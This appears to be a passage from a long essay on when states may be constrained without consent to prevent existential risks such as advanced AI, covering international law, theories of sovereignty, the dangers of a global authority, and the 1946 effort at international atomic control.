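| Expected value of the future (Taylor) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Expected value of the future (MacAskill) | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The paper rates 2035 highest because a tiny group is more likely to seize power if advanced AI arrives early, and authoritarian countries have more influence if it arrives late. Preventing an AI takeover is therefore worth more in the 2035 world, although people who can work on the problem immediately may be able to reduce the risk more in the 2027 world. The paper gives these figures with little confidence and says that estimates made on another day could easily favor 2027.

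Their comparison is between worlds where AI arrives at different dates, so it does not show that governments in any one world should wait. But it does weaken the assumption that the nearest deadline is the most important. If AI cannot do all AI research until 2035, governments have time to test ways of verifying an agreement, and a hasty treaty could be worse than a careful one a few years later.

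If such AI arrives in 2027, MacAskill and Taylor expect no binding international agreement on it to be in place. A critical period can also be too short for states to agree on limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a thought experiment in which the history of the twentieth century happens ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier choice. Treaties that normally take years would have to be largely ready before such an acceleration began.

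### Bottlenecks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will transform society much more slowly. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, they distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. Building a better language model is an invention, turning it into a legal research tool is an innovation, and getting law firms to use it is diffusion. Each stage can delay the next, so society may change slowly even if models improve suddenly. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and advises governments to improve resilience and promote diffusion.

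If AI spreads slowly through the economy, governments will have time to watch its effects and correct their rules, and no single treaty is likely to determine the long-term future. But this argument applies better to the economy as a whole than to some specific dangers. A laboratory can use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for law firms to adopt it, and someone who uses AI to design a virus needs only one that works. Slow diffusion might therefore do little to delay a catastrophe, even if it made it harder to automate 99 percent of the economy.

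The dispute was still open in 2026. In May, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) presented the fundamental question as whether AI is "normal". In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded on 2 July, Ord argued for a wide range of possible dates and said that transformative AI was likely a decade away. He considered self-improving AI uniquely dangerous but thought it might not work at all. Rapid progress in the models does not settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delays to come after invention.

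### Signs of a critical period

A merely busy period could have just as many new models, accidents and summits as a critical one. Sytsma advises governments to track whether leads are starting to reinforce themselves, not just which tests AI can pass. Useful measures include how fast AI use is spreading, how much countries are investing in hardware, and how much developers learn from deploying their systems.

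The time rivals need to catch up is informative, but it can mislead when progress speeds up. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a rival that stays three months behind trails by as much progress as once took thirty months. Governments should therefore ask what the leader can do that others cannot, as well as how many months separate them. If research speeds up as AI does more of the work, without a matching rise in staff or computing power, that would be evidence for an intelligence explosion. If AI does more of the work but the pace hardly changes, bottlenecks are probably holding research back.

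Another sign that the opportunity for agreement is closing would be a leading country no longer needing foreign chip equipment, since it would have less reason to bargain. So would developers learning to train dangerous models in small, scattered data centers, which inspectors may be unable to find. The opportunity is not closing if governments could get the same agreement in five years, with equally good inspection and without needing more countries to sign.

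It would also help to watch whether governments give up temporary powers on time. Governments that end emergency controls when they promised to are still correcting themselves. If they keep extending the controls, and each extension makes the next one easier, that would resemble MacAskill's escape velocity.

Clear evidence that the period is critical may arrive too late, since in Sytsma's model the follower's measures become less effective as the gap with the leader grows. Governments could agree in advance on which measurements would trigger stricter limits, and train inspectors before they are needed. If the period turned out not to be critical, governments would have spent money on some inspectors they didn't need.

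## When a state may be constrained without its consent

A government can defeat such preparations by turning inspectors away, even if every other government agrees that the period is critical. The others must then either accept the danger or impose a limit. Premise 4 requires an imposed limit to be permissible as well as useful.

A hypothetical case can test the arguments. A state of 50 million people plans an experiment that might benefit it greatly. Competent experts at home and abroad give the experiment a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. The government has heard every appeal to stop and intends to go ahead.

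### Harm to others

John Stuart Mill held that society may coerce people to prevent harm to others, but not for their own good. The simplest justification applies this principle to states:

1. A state's right to run its own affairs does not include a right to endanger outsiders who have not agreed to the danger.
2. An existential risk endangers everyone, wherever it begins.
3. People may use necessary and proportionate means to stop others from endangering their lives.
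4. So other states may stop a state from creating an existential risk.

In the test case, the expected death toll is 80 million, and only half a million of those people are the state's own citizens.

The first premise has some support in law. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that had damaged crops and trees across the American border. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) extend the idea to uncertain dangers using the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious and irreversible harm. They argue that this principle and the human right to life together already oblige states to regulate AI, although nobody knows how likely AI is to cause extinction. But a state's duty to regulate AI does not imply that other states may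 enforce that duty. A war to enforce it could also do irreversible harm, so the precautionary principle counts against rash coercion too.

Premise 3 is harder to defend when the harm is only a risk. The smelter had already done damage, whereas the experiment would probably hurt nobody. All states impose some risk on their neighbors through aircraft, reactors and farm animals, and if any risk justified coercion, every state would be justified in coercing every other. The argument for coercion also applies to the nine nuclear-armed states, which expose everyone else to some chance of nuclear winter. Hardly anyone concludes that other countries may disarm them by force. The usual reason is that trying would be far too dangerous, but that depends on how strong these states are, not on their rights.

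### Sovereignty as responsibility

After the genocide in Rwanda and NATO's disputed bombing campaign over Kosovo, Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty. In its 2001 report, the commission argued that governments hold authority in order to protect their people, and that if a government cannot or will not protect them from serious harm, the responsibility passes to other states. Someone who accepts this and considers risking human extinction a failure to protect can conclude that other states may intervene.

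*What if states don't listen?* extends the principle in this way, arguing that it carries far more weight when an atrocity would be global and affect later generations. The commission's report offers some support, because it covered loss of life that was already under way or that people had reason to fear, and environmental catastrophes that a state would not deal with.

Governments adopted something narrower in the 2005 World Summit Outcome. In paragraph 138, each state accepts a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139, states declare that they are prepared to act together through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means are inadequate and a government is manifestly failing to protect its people from these crimes. The text does not cover the test case of a reckless experiment, because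 such an experiment is not one of the four crimes and most of the people it endangers live outside the state. States could, however, agree on a broader text.

Most states and legal experts think that such interventions need the Council's approval, according to *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026). Britain claims an exception for extreme humanitarian distress when there is no practicable alternative to force, but few other states accept it. Many governments fear that states will use the doctrine as a pretext, as Russia did in 2022 when it falsely accused Ukraine of genocide.

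The 2011 intervention in Libya added to these fears. Security Council Resolution 1973 reaffirmed Libya's sovereignty and authorized force to protect civilians, though *What if states don't listen?* mistakenly presents it as a finding that Libya was not sovereign. The intervening states then helped rebels overthrow the government, which made Russia and China more suspicious of later requests.

### What states would have agreed to

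Another justification adapts Hobbes's argument for government:

1. People who can all kill one another have good reason to accept a common power, and this reason makes its authority legitimate.
2. Technologies that could end humanity make states vulnerable in the same way.
3. So reasonable states would accept a common power over these technologies, and others may treat a state that refuses as if it had agreed.

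Hobbes did not take this step. He thought rivalry between states caused individuals much less misery than life without government, because states "uphold the Industry of their Subjects" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). People can farm and trade behind a border while their rulers threaten one another. But no border would protect them from an experiment that killed everyone, so his reason for exempting states does not apply to the test case.

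Suppose governments had to choose a rule before knowing which of about 200 states would want to run the experiment. Each would have a one in 200 chance of losing the benefits, but would share the danger whichever state ran it. They would almost certainly agree to a ban. They would be much less likely to let any alarmed government bomb the host state, because each might be the host in a false alarm. Hypothetical consent therefore supports an impartial procedure more than enforcement by a single state.

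The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a state's actual refusal does not matter, appealing to its hypothetical consent adds little to the claim that the limit is reasonable.

### People not yet born

The last justification starts from the idea that future lives matter as much as present ones. Extinction would prevent all of them, and future people cannot vote, bargain or fight to protect their interests. If no present government is entitled to risk their existence, others may act on their behalf.

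This argument is the only one of the four that would still apply if everyone alive voted for the experiment. Its weakness is that people who never exist cannot complain of being harmed, so it must also claim that a world without them would be worse. Another weakness is that future people cannot dismiss a representative who misjudges what they would want.

*What if states don't listen?* reports a proposal by the UN Secretary-General to have the Trusteeship Council represent future generations. The Council, inactive since 1994, supervised territories whose peoples did not yet govern themselves. This is an awkward precedent because colonial powers also claimed to rule for the benefit of people who had no say.

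### Reasons to refuse outside authority

Self-determination is a people's right to govern itself. It gives the host state's citizens a strong claim against foreigners who want to choose their rulers or rewrite their laws, but only a weak claim to run an experiment that could kill everyone else. If the host is a dictatorship, however, its people never chose the experiment, and an attack to stop it could still kill them.

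The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as not being exposed to anyone's arbitrary power. On this view, a foreign state that could strike at will would be objectionable even if it never struck. But a government that runs the experiment also has arbitrary power over everyone else's lives, so the same ideal supports restraining both that government and the foreign state that enforces limits on it.

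Kant thought that reason pointed toward a world republic, but feared that the world would instead get a universal despotism ending "in the graveyard of freedom". The liberal philosopher John Rawls followed Kant, expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire troubled by civil strife as regions fought for their freedom.

These are reasons to refuse a permanent authority over everything, whose dangers could outlast any benefit, but they do not give each state a right to do as it likes. Rawls opposed world government, yet he would have let an organization of well-ordered peoples use sanctions, and in grave cases military force, against human rights violations. Someone could likewise oppose world government and still support closing one laboratory by force.

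Postcolonial critics ask who would impose the limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early European plans for perpetual peace did not recognize non-European peoples as equals, and H. G. Wells's world state included a civilizing mission. *What if states don't listen?* would accept limits even if they fell mainly on poor countries, arguing that selective justice is no worse than no justice when humanity's survival is at stake.

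That answer is reasonable for one experiment that really would kill everyone, but it is weaker as a general policy. If powerful countries do most of the dangerous work, enforcement against weak ones leaves most of the risk in place. Such enforcement also gives weak countries a reason to stop cooperating, as Indonesia did when it withheld virus samples because it could not afford the resulting vaccines.

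### What the law now allows

The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* lists three exceptions to the ban on force between states: the affected state's consent, authorization by the Security Council, and self-defense. The same exceptions apply to sabotage in an AI race if the sabotage is serious enough to count as force.

The Council has the widest powers, since the Charter sets no minimum probability for a threat to the peace. In 2014, it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat. It could declare the experiment a threat too, unless the state or an ally willing to protect it had a veto.

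A state can act in self-defense without a Security Council vote, but Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an armed attack. The United States and some other countries also claim a right to act against an imminent attack, as Just Security notes. Other states, especially in the Global South, reject this, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye. The classic test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces entered American territory and destroyed a ship that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

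The dispute resurfaced when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) reports that the United States told the Security Council it was acting in self-defense and in collective self-defense of Israel. D’Alessandra replies that a threat does not justify self-defense unless an armed attack is imminent. American intelligence had concluded only that Iran could begin to develop intercontinental missiles before 2035 if it tried. The Jerusalem Post reported that more than 100 international lawyers found no evidence of an imminent threat. The State Department's legal adviser answered that the campaign was part of a conflict already years old, so there was no need to assess imminence.

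The experiment is not an armed attack, even if it is due to start tomorrow. Some lawyers would relax the imminence requirement for extremely grave threats, but a danger that nobody intends would still be hard to describe as an attack.

A draft treaty on superintelligence tries to avoid this problem. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, from the website of a 2025 book that argues such AI would kill everyone, treats any project to build it as grounds for preemptive self-defense. A party with credible evidence of a project could sabotage, seize or destroy its computers, even in a country that had not joined the treaty. Except in emergencies, the party would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The draft rules out annexation and regime change, and a council of the treaty's members would review each action, but apparently only afterward. Countries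 that joined would consent to this treatment. The treaty could not bind countries that stayed out, so it would not change whether an attack on them was lawful.

The remaining legal argument is necessity. Under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state may sometimes be excused for breaking an obligation. It must meet all of these conditions:

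- Its action is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- The action does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation does not itself exclude a plea of necessity.
- The state did not contribute to the situation.

When the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, Britain bombed it outside British waters to burn the leaking oil, and no country protested. Britain gave no legal justification, but the case fits the conditions well. In 1997, the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had not met them when it abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube because of environmental dangers. The court accepted that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found that Hungary had other means available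 and had helped to create the situation.

A 1 percent chance of extinction is grave, but it does not make extinction certain or inevitable. Lawyers could argue that the peril is the risk itself, which the experts have established. Even if that argument succeeded, necessity could not excuse an attack, because it never excuses aggression or the breach of any other rule to which international law permits no exceptions. It might excuse breaking a trade agreement to cut off the laboratory's supplies, or freezing the government's assets.

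Necessity is also easy to abuse. In August 1914, Germany's chancellor defended the invasion of Belgium by telling parliament that necessity knows no law. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* points out that a government can invoke necessity to violate the rights of states that are not responsible for the danger.

Sloane (2012), in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, doubts that Article 25, which sets out the necessity defense, was established custom. The International Court of Justice endorsed the rule in 1997 by citing only the International Law Commission's draft, and the Commission then cited the Court. Sloane adds that national legal systems have legislatures and courts to limit such a defense, whereas international law has few reliable equivalents.

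### Iraq

In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. UN inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in November, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear program and asked for months more to finish their work. The United States and Britain could not get a new resolution authorizing force. They argued that earlier resolutions already authorized it, and invaded in March. Search teams later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. Well over 100,000 civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion.

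The suspicion that Iraq had banned weapons had some basis, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden a nuclear program from inspectors before 1991. Other states may not believe a government that has hidden weapons before, even when it no longer has any. But Iraq's supposed weapons were never an existential threat, and inspection was a working alternative to invasion. The governments that judged the evidence also wanted to remove Iraq's ruler, and nobody could overrule them.

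*What if states don't listen?* expressed doubt in 2022 that talk of such weapons would win as much support for intervention as it once had. Four years later, the American government gave Iran's nuclear program as one reason for war. D'Alessandra notes that President Trump had earlier said American bombing in June 2025 had "obliterated" the program.

Letting each government decide for itself when to constrain another state leads to more false alarms, just as letting any of 20 governments approve a reckless experiment makes one more likely. Requiring a majority to agree would almost eliminate the problem if governments rarely erred and did so independently. In practice it protects less, because governments that share intelligence tend to make the same mistakes.

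### How probable a catastrophe must be

In the test case, most alarms would be false even if the experts were exactly right about the risk. Stopping 100 such experiments would prevent one catastrophe on average, and nobody would learn which experiment would have caused it.

One way to decide whether force is proportionate is to compare the expected deaths it would cause with those it would prevent. Suppose an air strike on the laboratory would kill 5,000 people and has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that kills 5 million more. The strike would cause an expected 55,000 deaths. If it has an even chance of preventing the experiment, it would prevent an expected 40 million. The two numbers would be equal if the experiment's risk were about one in 73,000.

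If the host has a large nuclear arsenal, the strike might have a 10 percent chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion people. The expected death toll is then 200 million, five times the number saved, and the strike would save as many lives as it took only if the experiment's risk were 5 percent. The experiment is equally dangerous in either country, but the calculation supports bombing the weak one and tolerating the strong one. So the bias that postcolonial critics object to could arise even if every enforcer acted in good faith.

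A threshold of one in 73,000 is also far too low to use in practice. Nobody can reliably distinguish that risk from one in a million, and a hostile government could easily find an expert to supply the figure it wanted. The calculation ignores the difference between killing people and failing to save them. Many people think bombing bystanders requires much more than a small expected gain to justify it, although few would oppose it if the alternative were certain extinction.

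It makes sense to require more evidence for harsher measures. An uncertain probability may be enough to require a report or an inspection, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Sanctions should be imposed only if independent experts have confirmed the risk. Force should be used only if the risk is far above the break-even point, to allow for errors and for the enforcer's own interests.

Counting future people changes the result. If humanity's future would otherwise contain 10^16 people, a one in a billion chance of extinction amounts to 10 million expected deaths. It could then seem worth bombing any laboratory that nobody could prove safe.

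One reply is that war could also end humanity. If a nuclear war has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, the strike on the nuclear-armed state adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. If the strike were meant to stop an experiment with a one in a million chance of disaster, it would add 2,000 times as much risk as it removed. But if the experiment had a 1 percent chance of disaster, the strike would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, more than the 0.1 it adds. Someone concerned only with humanity's long-term survival would therefore favor that strike, even though it is expected to kill five times as many living people as it saves.

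This reply fails for a defenseless country, since attacking it might carry almost no risk of a wider war. Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain level, but any exact cutoff looks arbitrary. Others deny that anyone may kill living people for the sake of people who might never exist. A rule for using force should not depend on this unsettled question, because every government could claim some tiny chance of saving an enormous number of future people.

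### Where the positions agree and disagree

Despite their differences, supporters of all four justifications, and many of the critics, could accept these conditions for imposing a limit:

- The danger threatens people outside the state, and nobody could undo the harm.
- Someone other than the enforcer has checked the evidence.
- Milder measures have failed, or there is no time to try them.
- The measure is aimed only at the dangerous activity and ends when the activity does.
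- The harm it is likely to do is much smaller than the harm it is likely to prevent.
- The enforcer would accept the same treatment.

They disagree most about what is permitted when the Security Council is deadlocked. On a strict reading of the Charter, nobody may then attack the laboratory. Someone who relies on the harm principle might consider an attack illegal but morally right, as some people judged NATO's bombing over Kosovo to be. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would support an attack at a lower probability of catastrophe and against a stronger state. A postcolonial critic would want the rule applied to a great power first.

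## How a global authority could itself do lasting harm

Even if governments are justified in closing a foreign laboratory by force, the body they create to do it will exist afterward. Premise 4 also requires that limits on sovereignty do more good than harm, and some of the worst harm could come long after the original danger has passed. This risk is small for a duty to file reports, grows with an authority's power to compel states, and is greatest for a world government.

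### A tyranny with no rivals

The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, but the main ones did not last. The economist Bryan Caplan asks why in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. The Soviet Union and China changed course under leaders who no longer wanted to make the sacrifices the old system required, although Stalin and Mao had been secure while millions starved. Caplan concludes that such regimes withstand terrible results and are most vulnerable when a leader dies and a skeptic succeeds him.

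Contact with freer countries helps create those skeptics, because senior officials see that people elsewhere are richer and happier and lose faith in their own system. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea has, but it then learns little from others and falls behind, until foreign states can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would avoid both problems. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and no rival would overtake it if it stagnated.

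New technology could make succession safer for the regime. Brain scans or genetic tests might expose skeptics before they rose to power, and life extension might keep one ruler in office for centuries. MacAskill adds in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that even democracies could become autocratic once rulers no longer need human workers or soldiers.

Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if that number falls to one. He admits that these figures are guesses, but they show how much he thinks political unification raises the risk.

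A footnote to the chapter reports Bostrom's reply that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Under the present system, a country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subdue everyone else. Caplan answers that modern communications would let others copy the breakthrough before that could happen. His answer is less convincing if AI speeds up research so much that stolen secrets are out of date by the time others copy them. His 0.1 percent estimate also applies only if countries stay separate for a thousand years, and refusing to found a world government does not guarantee that they will.

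### Losing the alternatives

A world government could do lasting harm without becoming totalitarian. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues against world government in an essay for the Cato Institute. People under a bad government can now sometimes emigrate, which he calls voting with their feet. Emigrants have a better reason than voters to learn about their options, because their choice decides which government they live under, while a single ballot almost never decides an election. Under a world government, nobody could emigrate to escape it, and voters would have to judge its policies in places they knew little about.

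Somin accepts that a world government might open the borders between its regions, so that more people could move than can today. But they still could not escape its central decisions.

Somin also fears that a democratic world government would eventually become a dictatorship. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance within a century would be about 63 percent. Somin gives 37 percent, which is the chance that it would not happen. A dictatorship with the world's only nuclear weapons could use them against a rebellious city without fear of retaliation.

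Caplan and Somin both value competition between governments. A country that treats people badly may lose workers and investment, and trying different policies side by side shows which ones work. But such experiments are useful only if a failure mainly hurts the country that tried the policy. Countries can safely try different tax systems, but not different safety standards for a virus that could kill everyone. A state with lax rules can also attract dangerous work by competing for researchers. The value of competition is therefore a good objection to a global authority over taxes or schools, but a weak one to common rules for the most dangerous laboratories.

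Somin thinks the major powers can solve most global problems without a common government. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most greenhouse gases, and each is large enough to know that an agreement would probably fail without it, so none could expect to free-ride on the others. This reasoning works for emissions, where a few small holdouts do little damage, but not for a danger that one small state could unleash alone.

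### Fighting over the center

Any body that could overrule every state would be worth a great deal to whoever controlled it. In a standard economic model of contests, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal blocs would together spend half of what control was worth to each of them, and five would spend 80 percent. If doubling the authority's powers doubled the value of controlling it, the blocs would spend twice as much on lobbying, bribery and threats.

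Great powers would therefore want to know who would run the authority before they joined. Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that Russia and China would reject an order dominated by the United States, however liberal its rules. If other states went ahead without them, the new authority would need its own nuclear forces to face the powers outside it. Armed rivals would remain, and nuclear war between them would still be possible.

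Some people have proposed starting a war to create a world government. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, recounts that the American writer James Burnham wanted the United States to destroy the Soviet Union while the US alone had atomic weapons, and then form a world government.

A state might also fight to stop an authority from forming. Suppose a government values independence at 1 and permanent rule by its rivals at 0.2. It thinks a war would have an even chance of preventing the new authority and would reduce the value of either outcome by 0.2. Fighting is then worth 0.4, twice as much as submitting. But if the authority would last for only a fifth of the period the government cares about, submitting is worth 0.84 and fighting 0.72, so the government would submit. Permanence makes limits valuable under premise 3, but it can also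 give a state reason to go to war to prevent them.

### Response risk

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) uses the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against catastrophe will do net harm. Its main evidence is the history of emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its provisions still underpin much American surveillance. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack led the country to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear launch. The threat of extinction could be used to justify more extreme measures than the threats of terrorism and nuclear war have.

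Surveillance might also miss those who create many of the worst dangers. Cremer and Kemp point out that armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states create these dangers and also control the means of surveillance.

A study of natural disasters found that more people died under governments that used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for each disaster's size and severity. This suggests that emergency powers may do harm, but badly run governments may both rely more on them and save fewer lives.

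Bostrom left open whether ubiquitous surveillance and preventive policing would be desirable overall, so Cremer and Kemp overstate his position when they call these measures his "preferred solution" to the vulnerable world. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another criticism of Bostrom, defended him similarly and thought he would agree that totalitarianism is an enormous risk. But an ambitious government could still quote the recommendation without the qualifications.

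Another reply is that doing nothing also has risks, and that Cremer and Kemp themselves favor some limits. They ask why researchers so rarely consider banning dangerous technologies, and cite the 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon as a success. A worldwide ban limits sovereignty, and somebody has to check that states obey it. So Cremer and Kemp's argument is about which limits to adopt and who should approve them. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider such policies first, partly because citizens often seem more cautious than their governments. These assemblies would be a useful check on a permanent institution, though they might be too slow in an emergency.

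### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a set of limits lowers the risk of extinction by 6 percentage points but raises the risk of a permanent tyranny by 4 points, and that the tyranny would destroy 90 percent of the future's value. In expectation, the limits then save 6 percent of that value and lose 3.6 percent (4 × 0.9), for a net gain of 2.4 percentage points.

| Assumption | Extinction risk removed | Tyranny risk added | Value a tyranny destroys | Net effect |
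|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6 points | 4 points | 90% | +2.4 |
| The limits work half as well | 3 | 4 | 90% | −0.6 |
| Tyranny is more likely | 6 | 7 | 90% | −0.3 |
| Tyranny is much worse than extinction | 6 | 4 | 160% | −0.4 |
| The limits also prevent some tyrannies | 6 | 1 | 90% | +5.1 |

Smaller errors can erase the gain if they occur together. If the limits remove 4.5 points of extinction risk instead of 6, and add 5 points of tyranny risk instead of 4, the gain is zero. Each estimate has changed by only a quarter, and nobody can estimate either risk that precisely. The fourth case is also possible, since Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

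The more a world government reduced extinction risk, the greater the risk of tyranny that could be justified. In the earlier example, uniting states removed three quarters of a 20 percent extinction risk per century, which raised humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years from 11 to 60 percent. Suppose the world government had Caplan's 25 percent chance of becoming a tyranny, and that tyranny would be permanent and destroy 90 percent of the future's value. The 60 percent chance of survival would then be equivalent to a 46 percent chance without the risk of tyranny, still far above 11. If the present extinction risk is only 2 percent per century, uniting states on the same assumptions would lower the equivalent chance from 82 to 74 percent. Someone could therefore accept Caplan's estimate and still support world government, but only if extinction risk is high.

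### Designing a safer authority

Giving the authority a narrow task could reduce the danger of tyranny. The philosopher Francis Cheneval proposes moving only the control of nuclear weapons above the level of the state. Nuclear control suits a narrow authority unusually well. Deudney writes that all the world's weapons-usable uranium and plutonium would roughly fill a high school basketball gymnasium, and that these materials give off detectable radiation. Biology laboratories and AI chips have many more peaceful uses, so their inspectors would see far more of ordinary life. Caplan warns that a world environmental agency able to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

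States could also divide the authority's powers, so that one body inspected, another judged violations and national governments kept the armed forces. Somin doubts that such divisions would last, because central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, especially in crises. An authority meant to prevent catastrophes might gain power in the same way, because it would deal with crises all the time.

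A right to leave would protect member states from an authority that became oppressive, but it would also let a state leave to build a forbidden weapon. Requiring a year's notice would help if the weapon took longer than that to build, but would achieve little if the state had already prepared in secret.

### Deudney's system of mutual restraint

Deudney wants to end the nuclear rivalry between states without creating a world state. In his comparison, nuclear weapons have turned states from billiard balls into eggs, which break when they collide. He proposes something like an egg carton to keep them apart, where advocates of a world state would build one bigger ball. His system would have these main parts:

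- States list all their weapons-usable nuclear material, stop making plutonium and enrich less uranium.
- They dismantle every deployed nuclear weapon. No state or international body may keep one ready for use.
- They keep the means to rebuild weapons at isolated, heavily fortified sites. The sites are alike in every member state, and members monitor one another's.
- They change their constitutions in parallel, so that no leader can decide alone to use nuclear weapons. Leaders who break the rules can face criminal trial.
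- They open weapons research and tests to one another, which makes it harder to gain an advantage in secret.
- They keep an explicit right to withdraw.

The rebuilding sites partly take the place of a world police force. If one state began making bombs, the others would notice and could do the same, so it would gain little. Deudney calls this a "virtual arsenal". Because nobody could launch immediately, governments would have time to negotiate. An earlier version relied more on a central body: a global agency would hold part of the launch codes and release them only under agreed conditions, according to the interviewer's summary in Deudney (2016), *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*.

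Craig objects that a state could hide a few bombs, which might be enough to dominate states that had none. Preventing this would require a system strong enough to search everywhere and punish violators, and such a system would become the kind of hierarchy that Deudney wants to avoid.

The virtual arsenal is only a partial defense against a state that cheats. If a cheating state attacked ten of a rival's rebuilding sites and had an 80 percent chance of destroying each, the rival would have an 89 percent chance of keeping at least one. But until a surviving site produced a weapon, the cheater could threaten the rival's cities. A crisis could also start a race to rebuild, in which the first state to finish would be tempted to strike. Deudney's system would make a surprise nuclear attack much harder, but not impossible.

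The threat of rebuilding weapons may deter an attack, but it would help less with other existential risks. For example, it does not stop a virus from escaping by accident. Open laboratories and shared decisions could still help, because foreign scientists might notice a danger that the host government had missed.

### Whether the authority could end on schedule

In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a fixed term, perhaps 20 years, unless people reauthorize them. If AI made society change much faster, the term could end after a certain amount of computation. His main reason is that AGI could enforce today's decisions indefinitely, although nobody yet knows enough to settle questions such as what rights AIs should have or who should own resources in space. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should expire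 after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

Temporary arrangements may also be easier to accept. Intelsat's founders began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. MacAskill writes that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But Intelsat ran communications satellites and had no power to disarm its members, so it is weak evidence that a powerful authority would give up its powers on time.

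An authority that could overpower all its members together could ignore its expiry date. But if a single member could overpower it, that member could defy its rules. The authority therefore has to be stronger than each member but weaker than a large group of them. Suppose it has 30 percent of the world's military power and ten members have 7 percent each. It can restrain any one of them, but any five acting together can shut it down.

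This balance is harder to achieve when two members are much stronger than the rest. Suppose two great powers each have 30 percent of the total power, the authority has 31 percent and all other states share 9 percent. The great powers could still shut the authority down together. But if the authority allied with one of them, the pair would have 61 percent, and the remaining states could not stop them. An authority over advanced AI would face this problem if the United States and China remained far ahead of everyone else.

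An expiry date works best against an institution that survives mainly through inertia. It also shortens the time in which somebody could seize control. If the risk of a takeover were 1 percent a year, the chance of a dictatorship would be about 18 percent over a 20-year term and 63 percent over a century. But a dictator who took over before the expiry date would ignore it, and officials could use each term to make the next one easier to secure, as in MacAskill's idea of escape velocity.

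The authority might also end too soon. If the danger lasted 200 years and each term lasted 20, members would have to renew the authority nine times. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance of passing, the authority would have only a 39 percent chance of lasting as long as the danger. Requiring unanimous renewal would let one reckless state end everyone's protection, while a simple majority might renew the authority out of habit.

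States would have the best chance of ending a global authority on time if it had inspectors but no army and borrowed forces from its members for each operation. When its term ended, the inspectors would go home, and the members would already have their forces back. Such an authority could close a laboratory in a small state, but against a great power it could do only what the other great powers were willing to risk.

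## The attempt to bring atomic weapons under international control

In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for atomic bombs. The negotiations lasted until 1949 and are the closest historical test of the argument for adopting global limits on states within a critical period. Many of the people involved believed that sovereign states could not manage atomic weapons safely, and that only a few years remained to remove the weapons from their control.

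### World authority or ruin

In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Albert Einstein argued in *The Atlantic Monthly* that the secret of the bomb should go to a world government founded by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. He feared the tyranny of such a government, but he feared another war more. He guessed that an atomic war might kill two thirds of humanity, but he did not expect extinction, because enough thinking people and enough books would be left to start again.

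This was a popular cause for a few years. Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace*, which blamed war on national sovereignty, was a bestseller. In 1949, more than 100 members of the US House of Representatives backed a resolution in favor of world federation. Support faded after the Korean War began in 1950.

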